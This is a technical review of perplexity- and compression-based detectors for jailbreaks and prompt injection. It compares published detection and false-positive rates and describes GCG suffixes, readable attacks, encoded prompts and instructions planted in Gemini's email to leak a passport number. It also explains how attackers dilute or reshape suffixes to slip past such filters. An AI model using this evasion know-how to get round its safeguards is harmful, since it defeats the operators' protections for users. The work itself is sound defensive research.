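Performance was measured with the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and gives more weight to the first. The perplexity threshold with the highest F2 score was close to 1,000. The last row of the table shows the results for a detector that also uses the length of the prompt.

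| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-made attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

A perplexity threshold of 400 catches nearly every suffix in this data, so its lower F2 score must come from false alarms. Based on the F2 scores, there were roughly 250 to 270 false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary test prompts, a false-positive rate of about 1%. Raising the threshold to 1,000 removes many of these but lets some attacks through.

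### Adding the length of the prompt

Many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were only a few words long. A suffix attack is longer because it consists of a complete request followed by a long string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier, made up of many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens.

On the test set, the classifier caught 355 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. The human-written prompts came from a public collection of 79 jailbreaks for GPT-4, and their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text. Their length did not distinguish them either, because many ordinary prompts had the same length and perplexity.

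The paper contradicts itself on whether the detector missed any machine-made attacks. The text says that every miss was a human-written prompt, but the table lists four machine-made misses. The reported F2 scores fit both versions. They imply one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts if there were four such misses, and about 17 if there were none. In both cases, the false-alarm rate is far below that of the simple threshold.

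However, the classifier may do worse on other suffix attacks. All of its machine-made examples came from one program with default settings, which added suffixes of similar length to short requests. These prompts fall in a narrow range of lengths and perplexities, and the classifier only had to learn that range. An attacker can get outside the range by putting the same suffix after a much longer request.

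### Dilution and windowed scores

Dilution by the surrounding text can hide even a suffix with very high perplexity. Suppose that a request of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 30 and a suffix of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 5,000. Because the average is taken over logarithms, the perplexity of the whole prompt is the square root of 30 × 5,000, or about 387. If the same suffix follows 500 ordinary tokens, the calculation is

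exp[(500 × ln 30 + 20 × ln 5,000) ÷ 520] ≈ 36.5

The prompt's overall perplexity is barely above the 30 of the ordinary text alone, and far below 200, which all of Alon and Kamfonas's real attacks exceeded. Ordinary text dilutes compression ratios in the same way. If 2,500 characters with a ratio of 0.48 precede 100 characters with a ratio of 0.82, the overall ratio is 0.49.

A windowed score avoids most of this. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, cut each prompt into ten-token pieces and flagged the prompt if any piece's perplexity was too high. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one piece completely, so the highest score in the example stays near 5,000 however long the rest of the prompt is. A ten-token suffix can be split evenly between two pieces, each of which then scores about 387. Overlapping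 windows would fix this with little extra computation, because the model only has to compute the surprisals once.

Jain and colleagues tested both the whole-prompt and the windowed filter on GCG suffixes of 20 tokens. They used five open models of about 7 billion parameters, each as both target and scorer. They set the thresholds at the highest perplexity found in a standard collection of harmful requests in plain English, without suffixes. Neither filter could block any of those requests, so every alarm on an attack was due to the suffix.

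At most 1% of the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one. The suffixes in these attacks were made without regard to the filter; the researchers separately tested attacks adapted to it. The next table shows the share of ordinary instructions that each filter wrongly flagged.

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Windows of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
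| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

On average, 93.7% of ordinary prompts passed the first filter and 91.1% passed the second. These rates partly reflect how the researchers set the thresholds. Harmful requests in the collection tend to be short commands with similar wording, so their highest perplexity is a poor guide to how much perplexity varies among ordinary instructions. A threshold chosen for a false-positive rate of 1% would flag fewer ordinary prompts, but Jain and colleagues don't report how many attacks it would miss.

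Checking a prompt in windows can also cause false alarms. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over a hundred, and a long prompt has many windows, any of which can trigger the alarm. If one ordinary window in a thousand crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt with 50 windows has a 4.9% chance of being flagged. An operator can compensate by using a higher threshold for longer prompts, but this again makes a short suffix in a long document harder to catch.

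### What the false-positive rates mean in use

If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and has a false-positive rate of 6.3% flags 1,000 attacks and about 62,900 ordinary prompts out of a million, so only 1.6% of its alarms are real. With the windowed filter's false-positive rate of 8.9%, only 1.1% of the alarms are real.

The contradiction in Alon and Kamfonas's paper matters because, by the same calculation, about 96% of alarms would be real if the detector raised one false alarm in 26,000 ordinary prompts, but only about 61% if it raised 17. Both figures assume that real traffic resembles the test data, and the first is also very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm.

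Jain and colleagues call it "untenable" to drop one ordinary request in ten, and suggest using perplexity to decide which prompts get further checks. For example, the system could have another model paraphrase a flagged prompt before answering it, which tends to destroy a suffix but preserve an ordinary request. It could also look for users who trigger the filter repeatedly. A false alarm would then use some extra computation or make the answer slightly worse, but the user would still get a reply.

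### Finding the suspicious tokens

A windowed filter shows roughly where the most anomalous text is, but the operator has to choose the window's length in advance. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that labels each token as ordinary or adversarial, so it can flag a suspicious stretch of any length.

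Surprisal alone is not a reliable way to tell whether a single token is adversarial. Ordinary text contains rare names and unexpected words, and an adversarial suffix contains some tokens that are easy to predict. An early version of *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection* (2023) points out that a surprising token between unsurprising ones is probably part of the normal text. The method therefore gives neighboring tokens the same label unless there is enough evidence that their labels differ.

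It does this by finding the labels with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of all tokens + λ × (number of changes between labels) + μ × (number of tokens labeled adversarial)

An ordinary token costs its surprisal under the language model. An adversarial token costs a fixed amount, calculated as if every printable symbol were equally likely. The λ term discourages scattered labels, and the μ term reflects the assumption that most tokens are ordinary. (The 2023 version prints the λ term with the wrong sign, which would reward changes; Hu and colleagues have it right on their later conference poster.)

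Suppose that each token labeled adversarial adds 10 bits to the total the detector minimizes, each change of label adds 6 bits, and μ is zero. A rare surname with a surprisal of 15 bits appears in the middle of an ordinary sentence. Labeling it adversarial would remove 5 bits from the total, but the two changes of label would add 12, so the surname is labeled ordinary.

Suppose the prompt ends with six tokens whose surprisals are 14, 16, 4, 15, 13 and 16 bits. They total 78 bits if labeled ordinary and 60 if labeled adversarial. Because the stretch runs to the end of the prompt, labeling it adversarial takes only one change of label, which adds 6 bits. This is less than the 18-bit reduction, so the method marks the stretch. The third token is easy to predict, and labeling it ordinary would reduce the total by 6 bits, but the two extra label changes would add 12, so the method labels it adversarial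 too.

The method is very close to the minimum description length principle. It has two codes for the prompt, one good for ordinary text and one that treats all symbols alike, and each switch between them adds bits. It marks a stretch as adversarial when switching codes there makes the whole description shorter.

The method finds the labeling with the lowest penalty without checking every possible one, of which there are about a trillion for a 40-token prompt. At each token, it keeps only the lowest penalty of any labeling so far that ends in "ordinary" and the lowest of any that ends in "adversarial". It calculates the next token's two values from these, so the time grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. The language model, which can be the smallest GPT-2, processes the prompt once and needs no further training.

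The second version of the method converts the same costs into probabilities. Each labeling gets a probability proportional to exp(−total cost), and the probability that a token is adversarial is the sum over all labelings that mark it as adversarial. Two tokens that the first version would both mark might get values of 0.55 and 0.99. An operator can set a threshold on these values or show them as a heatmap over the text, so that a reviewer can quickly see which part caused the alarm.

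Looking at neighboring tokens removes false alarms from isolated surprising tokens, but not those from a long stretch of unusual text. A block of code in an English email, like an adversarial suffix, is a run of tokens with high surprisal, so the method can distinguish the two only by how high the surprisals are.

### Subtracting the surprise that the model expects

Some text is hard to predict for innocent reasons. After "My name is", many continuations are plausible, and even a common name may have high surprisal. A language model's probabilities reflect this uncertainty before the next token appears. Their entropy is the average surprisal that the model would expect if its probabilities were correct. One can subtract it from the actual surprisal:

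adjusted surprisal = (surprisal − entropy) ÷ log₂(vocabulary size)

The division puts models with different vocabularies on a similar scale. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the divisor is 15.6 bits. If the entropy after "My name is" is 10 bits and the name that follows has a surprisal of 11 bits, the adjusted value is (11 − 10) / 15.6, or 0.06. After "the capital of France is", the entropy might be only 1 bit. A token with a probability of one in 30,000 there would have a surprisal of 14.9 bits and an adjusted value of 0.89.

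If the model's probabilities are accurate, the difference averages zero on ordinary text, whether the text is easy or hard to predict. In informal tests with GPT-2, ordinary tokens had adjusted values near 0, while tokens in a well-known suffix often had values between 0.5 and 1. Those tests give no detection or false-positive rates, so it is unclear how much the subtraction helps in practice.

The adjusted score also might not work with a stronger model. Chinchilla's compressed output for random data was barely larger than the input, which is possible only if the model gave nearly equal probability to every continuation. Its entropy must therefore have been almost as high as its surprisal, so the adjusted score for noise would be close to zero. The small network trained only on Wikipedia would have given noise a high score because it assigned high probability to wrong continuations. Better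 models make this mistake less often, so it would be safer to use the adjusted score alongside ordinary surprisal than alone.

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) use entropy differently, looking for a lasting rise from one part of the prompt to the next.

### Which ordinary prompts raise alarms

Perplexity is especially unreliable for very short prompts. The first token has nothing before it, so the usual calculation doesn't assign it a probability, and a three-token prompt has only two surprisals to average. If these are 15 and 11 bits, the average is 13 bits and the perplexity is 2¹³, or 8,192. In a hundred-token prompt, the same two surprisals would barely affect the average. Alon and Kamfonas got no score for single-token prompts such as "yes", "thanks" and "continue", which make sense as replies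 in a conversation. Scoring the new message together with the earlier ones would solve much of this problem.

Alon and Kamfonas also found high perplexities in prompts with code, mathematical expressions, irregular symbols, misspelled English and other languages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues add technical documentation and specialist jargon to this list. Some of these high scores come from the choice of scoring model. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, and a newer model trained on many languages and a lot of code should give these prompts lower scores. However, prompts in languages with little training text would probably still score higher than English ones. A service with one threshold for everyone would then flag some groups of users much more often than others.

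An overall false-positive rate hides these differences. A filter that flags 1% of all prompts may flag almost no encyclopedia questions but a large share of messages that contain code. An operator needs to measure the rate separately for each kind of traffic, or use different thresholds for, say, a coding assistant and a customer-service chatbot.

### From gibberish to readable attacks

The 2023 studies showed that perplexity detects GCG suffixes that were not adapted to evade it. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* tested perplexity, as a baseline for another detector, on a wider range of attacks against two sizes each of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The ordinary prompts came from GPT-4 conversations, reasoning exercises and a language-understanding benchmark.

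| Attack | What the text looks like | AUC of perplexity | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Gibberish suffix, from a variant of GCG | 0.98 to 0.99 | All six |
| GCG | Gibberish suffix | 0.96 to 0.99 | All six |
| AutoDAN | Readable text, evolved from a hand-written jailbreak | 0.70 to 0.82 | All six |
| AdvPrompter | Readable text from a language model | 0.34 to 0.69 | Vicuna and Guanaco |
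| PAIR | Readable text that a language model revises | 0.11 to 0.32 | Llama 2 and Vicuna |
| Cipher | Enciphered request with fixed instructions and examples | 0.01 to 0.03 | All six |

The last column lists the models under attack, not the models that computed the perplexity. The AUC for automated attacks varies by target because the program writes different text for each model. A hand-written jailbreak uses the same text against every model, so its AUC hardly changes. One well-known role-play prompt had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.53 for all six models.

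An AUC near 0, as with the Cipher prompts, means that the attack almost always has lower perplexity than an ordinary prompt. Much of the text in the Cipher prompts is a fixed set of instructions and examples, which gives the model plenty of context for predicting the rest. The ordinary prompts in the test had relatively high perplexity, possibly because many were short. Comparing attacks with ordinary prompts of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from length.

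Reversing the detector to flag low perplexity would turn an AUC of 0.02 into 0.98, but the reversed detector would miss almost every GCG suffix. A filter could flag both extremes. However, many long, well-written documents also have low perplexity, and prompts from attacks such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter can have mid-range perplexity.

For hand-written attacks, perplexity depends on the wording and has little to do with the attack's purpose. Across all 28 that the researchers tried against the smaller Vicuna model, the AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.999. Two prompts that used the same tactic in different words had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.13, and a prompt that forbids the model to refuse had an AUC of 0.008. The result for one jailbreak therefore does little to predict the result for another, even if both exploit the same weakness.

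In the same paper, perplexity caught 95% to 99% of GCG attacks with a false-positive rate of 4% to 7%, close to the average that Jain and colleagues found for their whole-prompt filter. It caught 78% to 94% of AutoDAN attacks, but wrongly flagged 30% to 43% of ordinary prompts. No service could use a filter with that many false alarms, even though AUCs of 0.70 to 0.82 may not sound especially bad.

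### Planted instructions in Gemini's email

The attacks so far all come from the user, whereas indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material the model retrieves. In Google's tests of its Gemini models, Shi, Lin and colleagues (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) planted instructions in emails and calendar entries that Gemini retrieved for a user. An attack succeeded if Gemini then sent the user's private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker.

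The study used three automated attacks. Beam Search adds a suffix of random tokens, much like GCG. Actor Critic and TAP use a language model to write and improve instructions in readable English. Actor Critic and Beam Search each cost less than $10 to produce a text that was highly successful against one version of Gemini 2.0.

The perplexity filter scored only the retrieved text, so that the user's words and the rest of the conversation wouldn't dilute the result. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would flag 1% of harmless emails, using ordinary spam as the harmless examples. On early versions of Gemini 1.5, the filter detected the following shares of attacks.

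| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic (readable English) | 0% | 0% |
| TAP (readable English) | 0% | 0% |

A more detailed table in the same paper lists Flash's 75% with no false positives. Shi and colleagues got their best results with 20-token windows, detecting 81% of Beam Search attacks with no false positives and 90.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These percentages seem to come from small samples, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16, and 81% and 90.5% match 17 and 19 out of 21. If there were only 16 attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The zeros for readable attacks are more convincing because they fit the low AUCs for PAIR and have a clear explanation.

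The researchers then tested the filter on Gemini 2.0, again with a false-positive rate of 1%. This time they reported the success rate of each attack's best text, which the attacker had prepared against a model without the filter. They counted an attempt as successful only if Gemini obeyed the text and the filter missed it.

| Attack | Success without a filter | Success with the perplexity filter |
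|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% |

The result for Beam Search doesn't necessarily contradict the detection rates of around 70%, because the two measure different things. A detection rate averages over all the texts an attack produces, while the success rate in this table is for the best one. If the filter catches most of the suffixes but misses one that works, the attacker can put that one in every email. The older Gemini 1.5 results may also not carry over to 2.0, since Shi and colleagues found that several defenses performed very differently on the two.

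Another defense did far better on the same attacks. A separate model was given only the user's request and Gemini's response, not the retrieved text, and judged whether the response made sense. With this check, the best planted texts succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Sending a passport number to a stranger is an odd response to a request for a summary, even if the planted sentence sounds natural. The check is weaker when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, for example when the user has asked Gemini to forward some emails and the planted text only changes the address.

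## What happened when both kinds of score were measured on the same text?

A compressor and a language model both estimate how many bits a text needs, but their scores don't always agree. The few studies that computed both scores on the same text show where they agree and where they differ, though most of these studies weren't meant to compare detectors.

### Two million real conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) has the largest sample, with 103,981 conversations. It draws them from 2.2 million chatbot conversations in six public datasets, taking up to 10,000 of each type from each dataset. Two of the datasets come from events at the DEF CON hacking conference where people tried to make models misbehave. The paper computes several complexity measures on the users' messages.

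One measure was the compression ratio under LZW, a compressor that builds a table of strings as it reads and replaces each repeated string with its number in the table. Another was the average surprisal per token under Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. A third was the number of tokens Gemma's tokenizer produces per byte.

The researchers report differences between groups as Cliff's delta. Delta is the chance that a random message from the first group has a higher value than a random message from the second, minus the chance that it has a lower one. It is 0 when neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 when the groups' scores don't overlap. Ignoring ties, the AUC is (1 + |delta|) ÷ 2, provided the detector can flag either high or low values, whichever works better.

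| Measure | Cliff's delta, successful jailbreaks against normal conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Variety of vocabulary | −0.18 | 0.59 |
| LZW compression ratio | −0.16 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per byte | Between −0.15 and 0.15 | At most 0.575 |
| Average surprisal under Gemma | Between −0.15 and 0.15 | At most 0.575 |

All of these results are close to guessing. The paper calls a delta below 0.15 negligible, so compression counts as a small effect and surprisal as negligible. But a surprisal delta of 0.14 would also count as negligible, so the study doesn't show that the compressor did better than the language model.

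The compression result also runs in the wrong direction for an anomaly detector. Assuming the comparison follows the order the paper names the groups, successful jailbreaks compressed slightly better than normal messages, so a filter that flags poorly compressible text would have an AUC of 0.42. Length could explain this. A longer message has more room for repetition, which lowers both its compression ratio and the variety of its vocabulary, and Creo and colleagues found that both measures fall as length rises. (They interpret this as longer texts being less compressible, but they define every measure so that higher means more complex, which implies the opposite.) All three effects in the table may therefore come from jailbreaks being a little longer.

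Differences between datasets are larger. The delta for LZW between the two DEF CON events was 0.39, an AUC of about 0.70, so the compression ratio separated messages by year better than it separated jailbreak messages from normal ones. Some datasets were also too small to supply 10,000 conversations of each type, so the mix of datasets probably differed between jailbreaks and normal conversations, which may account for part of the −0.16.

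The study's main limit is its definition of a jailbreak. Software scored each message for toxicity, and a conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's text scored above 0.5. This definition includes a user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return, but it may miss one who politely uses role-play to get instructions for a crime. The AUC of 0.58 therefore measures how well compression detects toxic exchanges, and is little evidence of how well it detects manipulated prompts.

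*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defenses, found a similar result for a perplexity filter tested on real, fluent jailbreaks. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 test records. Those records reused only 100 prompts, drawn from more than 40 public sources, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate attacks would be. The result still fits Alon and Kamfonas's finding that GPT-2's perplexity failed to catch human-written jailbreaks. The audit did not include a compressor.

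Creo and colleagues also found that LZW compression, tokens per byte, surprisal and vocabulary variety were moderately correlated with one another, while most other pairs of their measures were nearly uncorrelated. The compressor's and the language model's scores therefore depend on some of the same properties of a message, but one can't replace the other.

### How many bits a harmful request takes

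A related paper, *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024), uses code length to assess how easily a person could arrive at a harmful conversation. It defines a conversation's complexity as the Kolmogorov complexity of the user's side, given what both parties have said so far, and estimates it by summing the surprisals of the user's words under Llama 2. An appendix gives a version for compressors, which is the conditional code length with the conversation so far as the reference text.

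Unlike with an anomaly score, a low value on this measure is the cause for concern. A harmful conversation with a short code length takes little information to specify, so many people could stumble on it. In the data Burden and colleagues studied, the simplest harmful conversation took 43.7 bits with a model that had no safety training and 73.5 bits with a model that drafted several answers and discarded the harmful ones. An anomaly detector would probably pass these short, ordinary requests.

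The paper also compares zlib with three language models on three example conversations that all end with the same harmful answer. The user describes an elaborate film plot in the first, sends a short string that looks like a code in the second, and sends two short messages in plain English in the third. The paper labels the original lengths as bytes, but they match the printed text only if they are bits.

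| Bits for the user's side | Film plot | Coded string | Plain messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2,224 | 128 | 504 |
| zlib | 1,480 | 128 | 408 |
| GPT-2 | 354 | 108 | 103 |
| GPT-3 | 313 | 115 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 352 | 134 | 115 |

The plain messages are four times as long as the coded string. Zlib uses three times as many bits to encode them, but all three language models use slightly fewer bits for the plain messages than for the coded string.

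Zlib's scores are 8.0 bits per character for the coded string, 6.5 for the plain messages and 5.3 for the film plot. The difference between the two English texts is probably due mostly to their lengths, and it is nearly as large as the difference between English and the code. GPT-2's scores are 6.8, 1.6 and 1.3, which puts the two English texts close together and far from the code. A detector's threshold would therefore be easy to set with GPT-2 but hard to set with zlib. These are only three examples, and the zlib figures must leave out some overhead, since a standard zlib file for the 16-character coded string would take about 24 bytes.

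For a larger test, Burden and colleagues used a public collection from Anthropic of about 40,000 conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from four kinds of model. They kept the fifth of conversations rated most harmful and the fifth rated most harmless, then trained a classifier for each kind of model using only the complexity and length of the user's side. The AUC was 0.82 for the model without safety training. For models with three different kinds of safety training, it was 0.74, 0.62 and 0.46, although the last figure is based on only 22 harmful conversations.

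Complexity may have contributed little to the AUC of 0.82, which looks much better than any result in the study of real conversations. Complexity and length had a correlation of 0.949, so length accounts for about 90% of the variation in complexity, and the paper gives no result for length alone. Nearly everyone in the collection was also attempting an attack, so the classifier had to predict which attempts would succeed rather than tell attempts from ordinary use, as a prompt filter must.

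The same problem with length affects a case study in the paper. In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him and described destructive fantasies. Burden and colleagues found spikes in complexity where Roose asked about the chatbot's "shadow self". But they added up the surprisals in each message without dividing by its length. Some of these questions were much longer than his earlier ones, so length alone might have produced some of the spikes.

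### Counting characters per token

The characters-per-token filter from *Broken-Token* looks more like a practical detector. The tokenizer works like a crude compressor with a fixed dictionary derived from ordinary text. If every entry in GPT-4o's vocabulary of 200,000 takes the same 17.6 bits to encode, the threshold of 2.92 characters per token is equivalent to 6.0 bits per character. The other three tokenizers have different thresholds, but these convert to nearly the same value, between 6.3 and 6.4 bits per character.

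Zychlinski and Kainan took their ordinary prompts from seven public English-language datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways: as binary digits, in Base64, with a letter cipher, backwards, and in "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits.

The paper doesn't state a false-positive rate, but its accuracy figures allow a good guess. For each encoding, the researchers compared the same 19,816 ordinary prompts with an equal number of encoded ones. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. The detector is unlikely to have missed equal numbers of four such different encodings. It probably missed almost none, and the roughly 159 errors were the same ordinary prompts each time, which would be a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Reversed text, with an accuracy of 99.4%, would add about 80 missed attacks. The total of about 240 errors agrees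 with the reported overall accuracy of 99.8%. The same reasoning works for the other three tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each other encoding | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

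These are good results for a check that adds almost no computation, since the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway. At a false-positive rate of 0.8%, about 11% of alarms would be real if one prompt in a thousand were an encoded attack.

Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold on the same texts they used to measure accuracy. This usually overstates accuracy, but the effect should be small here because they fitted only one number to about 120,000 texts. The choice of ordinary prompts is a bigger concern, because about 60% of them come from two datasets, one about a video game and the other about a globe-shaped display used in science museums. A service whose users paste in source code, web links or tables of numbers would probably see more false alarms, and the paper doesn't test such prompts separately.

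#### Other languages and mixed prompts

Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the basic method can't reliably distinguish them from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan solve this with a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which covers these scripts poorly and often splits a single character across several tokens. Each of these tokens produces at least one character when decoded separately, usually a placeholder, so the total length of the decoded tokens is greater than the length of the text. In the paper's example, three Chinese characters become six tokens, so the total is at least twice the original length. The two lengths are equal for text in the Latin alphabet.

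The detector can use this ratio to recognize Chinese or Arabic and avoid a false alarm, but it then can't detect encoded text in those scripts. The researchers don't address this gap because they know of little evidence that such attacks work. They also didn't test languages such as Finnish or Turkish, which may have fewer characters per token than English. The second tokenizer wouldn't exempt these languages because they use the Latin alphabet.

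An attacker can also put an encoded passage inside ordinary text. The paper proposes a windowed score to detect this and shows an example with windows of five tokens. It doesn't report how often such short windows flag ordinary prompts, where a phone number or web address could easily fill a window.

#### Is it better than perplexity?

Zychlinski and Kainan conclude that characters per token detects encoded text better than perplexity does. They computed both scores for the same prompts using small versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 (270 million to 1.7 billion parameters). In their plots, the perplexities of ordinary and encoded prompts overlap, while characters per token separates them clearly. The paper gives no AUC for perplexity and no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

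The direction of the result is plausible, because perplexity is calculated per token, however short the tokens are. Binary digits are an extreme case. If the tokenizer splits them into groups of three, only eight groups are possible, and a model that has learned the pattern should give them a perplexity of about 8 or less, whereas an ordinary prompt might have a perplexity of 30.

Code length per character, which combines the two scores, would have been a fairer comparison for characters per token. The researchers found that the groups separate clearly when both scores are plotted together, as one would expect if this combination distinguishes them. This measure would still miss text written in binary digits, because each digit takes at most one bit, about the same as a character of ordinary English.

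Gzip would probably do worse than either on these attacks, though the paper doesn't include a file compressor, so these are predictions. Reversal and leetspeak, like the letter cipher, should barely change the compressed size. A binary-encoded prompt contains only zeros, ones and spaces, which a Huffman code can store in about 1.5 bits per character. The prompt's compression ratio before overhead would be about 0.19, far below that of English. Of the five encodings, only Base64 would look anomalous, and only if the prompt was long enough. Priming gzip with ordinary prompts should help it detect the cipher, reversal and leetspeak.

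Every attack in the test was an encoded version of a complete prompt, so the 99.8% accuracy doesn't measure how well the method detects adversarial suffixes or readable jailbreaks. A suffix contains many whole words and word fragments from the tokenizer's vocabulary, so it may have far more characters per token than a cipher does, and a readable jailbreak should have a normal number.

### When gzip and GPT-2 point in opposite directions

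The clearest disagreement between a compressor and a language model comes from research on detecting AI-written text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) measured gzip's compression ratio and GPT-2's perplexity on 200 samples from M4, a collection of human and machine writing. The ± figures give the spread within each group.

| Text | Gzip compression ratio | GPT-2 perplexity |
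|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.541 ± 0.03 | 40.0 ± 19.3 |
| Machine | 0.587 ± 0.04 | 30.2 ± 12.2 |

The machine text was more complex than the human text when measured with gzip but simpler when measured with GPT-2, and the two gaps were similar in size. Its compression ratio was 8.5% higher, while its perplexity corresponds to about 4.9 bits per token, 8% fewer than the human text's 5.3.

Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models choose probable continuations but use a wider vocabulary than people do. A text can be both predictable and hard to compress, as in a list of countries and their capitals. After a few entries, a language model gives each new capital a high probability because it learned the facts in training, but gzip must store almost every name in full because none has appeared before. When a person tells an odd story in a few plain words, the text compresses well because many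 strings repeat, but a language model can't easily predict the events. The study's figures on verbs support this explanation. In the machine text, 76% of verbs were distinct, compared with 57% in the human text.

Text length could also account for part of the disagreement. The human texts contained 61.6 verbs on average and the machine texts 50.2, so the human texts were probably longer, and gzip's ratio falls as texts get longer. Between a 100-character prompt and the 2,048-byte pieces that Delétang and colleagues compressed, each doubling of length lowers the ratio by roughly 0.11. If the human texts were 23% longer, as the verb counts suggest, length alone would lower their ratio by about 0.03, which is more than half of the observed gap of 0.046. This estimate is crude, but it shows that the samples should have been cut to equal length first. Verb variety also tends to fall as texts get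 longer, so the verb figures aren't independent evidence.

The disagreement could also come from the units, because perplexity measures bits per token and gzip's ratio measures bits per character. If the machine text's less common words made GPT-2's tokenizer produce 8% fewer characters per token, GPT-2 would need the same number of bits per character for both kinds of text, and the disagreement would shrink to the difference gzip measures between them. The study doesn't report characters per token.

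If the ± figures are standard deviations and the scores roughly follow bell curves, gzip would separate the two kinds of text with an AUC of about 0.82. GPT-2 would separate them in the opposite direction, with an AUC of about 0.67. gzip may therefore have outperformed GPT-2 here, though text length could explain much of its lead. In a larger set of texts from the same collection, the performance of a perplexity-based score varied with the source, with an AUC of 0.50 on Wikipedia articles and 0.76 on scientific abstracts.

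The disagreement matters when a compressor is used as a low-compute substitute for a language model. *ZipPy*, an open-source detector of AI-written text, explicitly uses compression ratios as an indirect measure of perplexity. On the M4 samples, a plain gzip ratio would have given the opposite indication from perplexity. *ZipPy* has some protection against this because it first primes the compressor with AI-written text, whereas Creanga and Dinu tested only gzip without priming.

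The result suggests that a jailbreak written by a language model could have a slightly unusual gzip compression score but a quite ordinary GPT-2 perplexity. Nobody has shown this, and it might not help a detector much, since many harmless prompts now contain machine-written text too.

#### Using the disagreement as a signal

Researchers who study memorization compare the two scores to judge whether a model saw a particular sentence during training. Low perplexity suggests that it did, but repetition can also make a sentence's perplexity low. Researchers correct for this by dividing the perplexity by the sentence's compressed size under zlib. Repetition lowers both numbers, whereas memorization lowers perplexity even when zlib can't shorten the sentence much.

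The idea of using the ratio of the two scores goes back to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2021. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested the ratio and the product of the scores as ways to rank candidate passages, and found that both improved the results only marginally. A prompt detector could use the same ratio to look for text that has high perplexity but compresses normally, as a letter cipher might, though the modest gain in memorization research is a reason not to expect too much from it.

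### The missing test on adversarial suffixes

No published study appears to compare gzip or zlib with a neural model's perplexity on adversarial suffixes at the same false-positive rate, although these are the attacks that perplexity detects best and the obvious ones to try a compressor on. The comparisons above used toxic conversations, encoded prompts or ordinary prose. Hurwitz and colleagues found that better compression doesn't reliably give better classification, but their studies involved sorting harmless texts by topic.

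*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) comes closest to this comparison. It replaces the neural network with counts of short word sequences, partly because perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, and sets the threshold so that 99.9% of real text passes. Like gzip, a table of counts is much simpler than a neural network and takes much less computation. But the table contains statistics from a large body of ordinary text, which unprimed gzip lacks, so gzip could still fail even if the table caught every suffix.

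The earlier estimates for 100-character texts suggest that gzip could separate some suffixes from English if every window has the same length, though less well than it separates random characters from English. A language model can also use the order of the fragments, which is where a suffix differs most from a sentence. Perplexity is therefore likely to detect suffixes better than gzip, but we can't infer from this whether gzip would catch half of them or almost none.

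Part of the test could use existing data. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* pairs suffix attacks with ordinary prompts of similar perplexity, and in a harder version the ordinary prompts have higher perplexity than the attacks. Its baselines are whole-prompt and windowed perplexity. Adding gzip would show whether a compressor catches any attacks that perplexity misses. The comparison would be unfair to perplexity, because the prompts were chosen to remove most of the difference it relies on.

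## Which kind of score is harder to evade?

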